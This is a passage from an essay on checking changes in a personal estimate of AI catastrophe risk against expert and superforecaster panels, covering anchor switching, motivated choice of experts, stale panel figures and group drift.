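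Disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters affects the change check much less because the check doesn't depend on which group has the right level. If the experts stay at 12% and the superforecasters stay at 2.13%, a fall of 1.44 in the personal estimate differs from each group's change of zero by 1.44.

The disagreement does matter if the groups' estimates move apart. Suppose that while the experts went from 5% to 6%, a panel of superforecasters went from 2% to 1%. The author's divergence from the experts would still be −1.64, but her divergence from the superforecasters would be only −0.74, barely over the threshold. She should explain the larger divergence, or she will end up using whichever group gives the smaller one.

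There is a little evidence that experts and superforecasters revise their forecasts in the same direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, both groups' averages rose, though from different starting levels. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. But the question was about impact, not catastrophe, and nobody has yet published repeated forecasts of catastrophe from either experts or superforecasters.

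### Choosing the experts afterwards

The easiest way to defeat the procedure is to change anchors. In December 2026 the author could have compared her 15% with the 12% of the tournament's AI experts, for a gap of +0.26. A year later she could compare her 4% with the superforecasters' 2.13%, for a gap of +0.65. By this measure she has become more worried relative to the forecasters, even though her own odds have fallen by three-quarters.

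She could do this without being dishonest. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) argue that the public keeps disagreeing about facts on which scientists largely agree because people form views of risk that suit their values, and that this also affects whom they accept as an expert. Their experiment described a scientist with excellent credentials and varied which side the scientist took on a disputed risk, such as climate change. People were more willing to accept the scientist as a knowledgeable expert when that position fitted their own cultural outlook.

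Someone who reasons this way can sincerely report that most real experts agree with her, because she no longer counts those who disagree. This is even easier with AI risk. Kahan and his co-authors chose subjects on which one side had to dismiss a body of scientific opinion. On AI risk, a reader who wants comfort can cite superforecasters with outstanding records, and a reader inclined to alarm can cite people who have spent their careers on the problem. Either reader can accept everyone's credentials and still find one kind more relevant this year than last.

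The experiment used subjects on which Americans were already divided along cultural lines, and AI may be less divisive, but the precaution takes almost no effort. The author should write one sentence in advance about why she trusts the group she has chosen, without mentioning its forecast. The reason should be one she can still check in a year, such as "They spend longer on the question than anyone else." "They take the problem seriously" is a weaker reason because it will probably turn out to mean that they agree with her.

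### When the fault lies with the anchor

An anchor can also appear to move because the reader has copied a different figure. Comparing the 2022 experts' 12% with the 2026 panel's 5% makes the danger seem to have more than halved, when only the people changed. The same mistake can happen on a single web page. In September 2026 the AIRO dashboard showed 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for a catastrophe from any cause. Somebody who copied the first figure and later returned and copied the second would record a rise of 0.51 in log-odds that never happened.

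The opposite problem is that an anchor can stay the same only because nobody has surveyed the experts again. The LEAP experts finished answering the catastrophe question on 10 June 2026. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it published the results. The Hugging Face breach followed in July and Coxon's resignation in September. A reader who looks up the panel in December still finds 5%, but that figure dates from June and is no evidence that the experts were unmoved by these events.

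The teacher has this problem in March. Her estimate fell from 10% to 4% in six months, a fall of 0.98 in log-odds, which is over the threshold. If the panel hasn't answered the question again in that time, she can't tell how much of the fall it would have shared. She can still write her explanation, but she can't finish the change check until the panel answers again.

For a private estimate with a deadline of 2100, a slow panel of the same people is a better reference than AIRO's weekly forecasts, which may move because the line-up of models has changed. AIRO is more useful as a second check on the direction of a change, over a period in which all four models stayed the same.

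Neither kind of anchor helps a person who drifts along with it. The teacher's brother might choose the safety leaders who answered the summit survey as his anchor. Their median was 25%, and some of them had read one another's memos before answering. Suppose he goes from 10% to 23% while the median at the next summit goes from 25% to 45%. His log-odds rise by 0.99 and theirs by 0.90, so his divergence is only 0.09 and he passes the check. If the same videos and friends moved everybody, he has only learned that he is a typical member of the group. An employee of an AI company who uses her colleagues' average would have the same problem, but with drift toward a more reassuring estimate.

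The Harvard audience is an extreme case. Someone who went from 50% to 70% that evening and used the room's median as her anchor would have had a divergence of zero. An anchor should therefore include people who don't read what she reads and don't gain from agreeing with her. Even then, she has no way to detect a mood that sweeps through a whole profession.

### Copying the panel

The advice in the previous section was to move the author's estimate between half and three-quarters of the way towards the panel's. If she then runs the change check on the combined figure, she will miss much of her own drift, because that figure is partly the panel's.

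With half the weight on the panel, her combined estimate was 8.8% in December 2026. A year later, her own estimate is 4% and the panel's is 6%, so the combined estimate is 4.9%. This looks like a moderate change, and its divergence from the panel is −0.82, half the −1.64 for her private estimate. If the panel has weight w, the divergence shrinks to (1 − w) times its true size. With a weight of three-quarters, it is −0.41, which is within the threshold, so she wouldn't investigate, and with full weight it is always zero.

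So the more she sensibly defers to the panel, the less drift the check can detect, unless she keeps her own estimate separate from the adjusted one. She can't separate them perfectly, because having seen the panel's 5%, she may lean towards it even when she tries to answer for herself. But the note should still have two lines for catastrophe, with 15% as the estimate to check next December and 8.8% as the one to act on until then.
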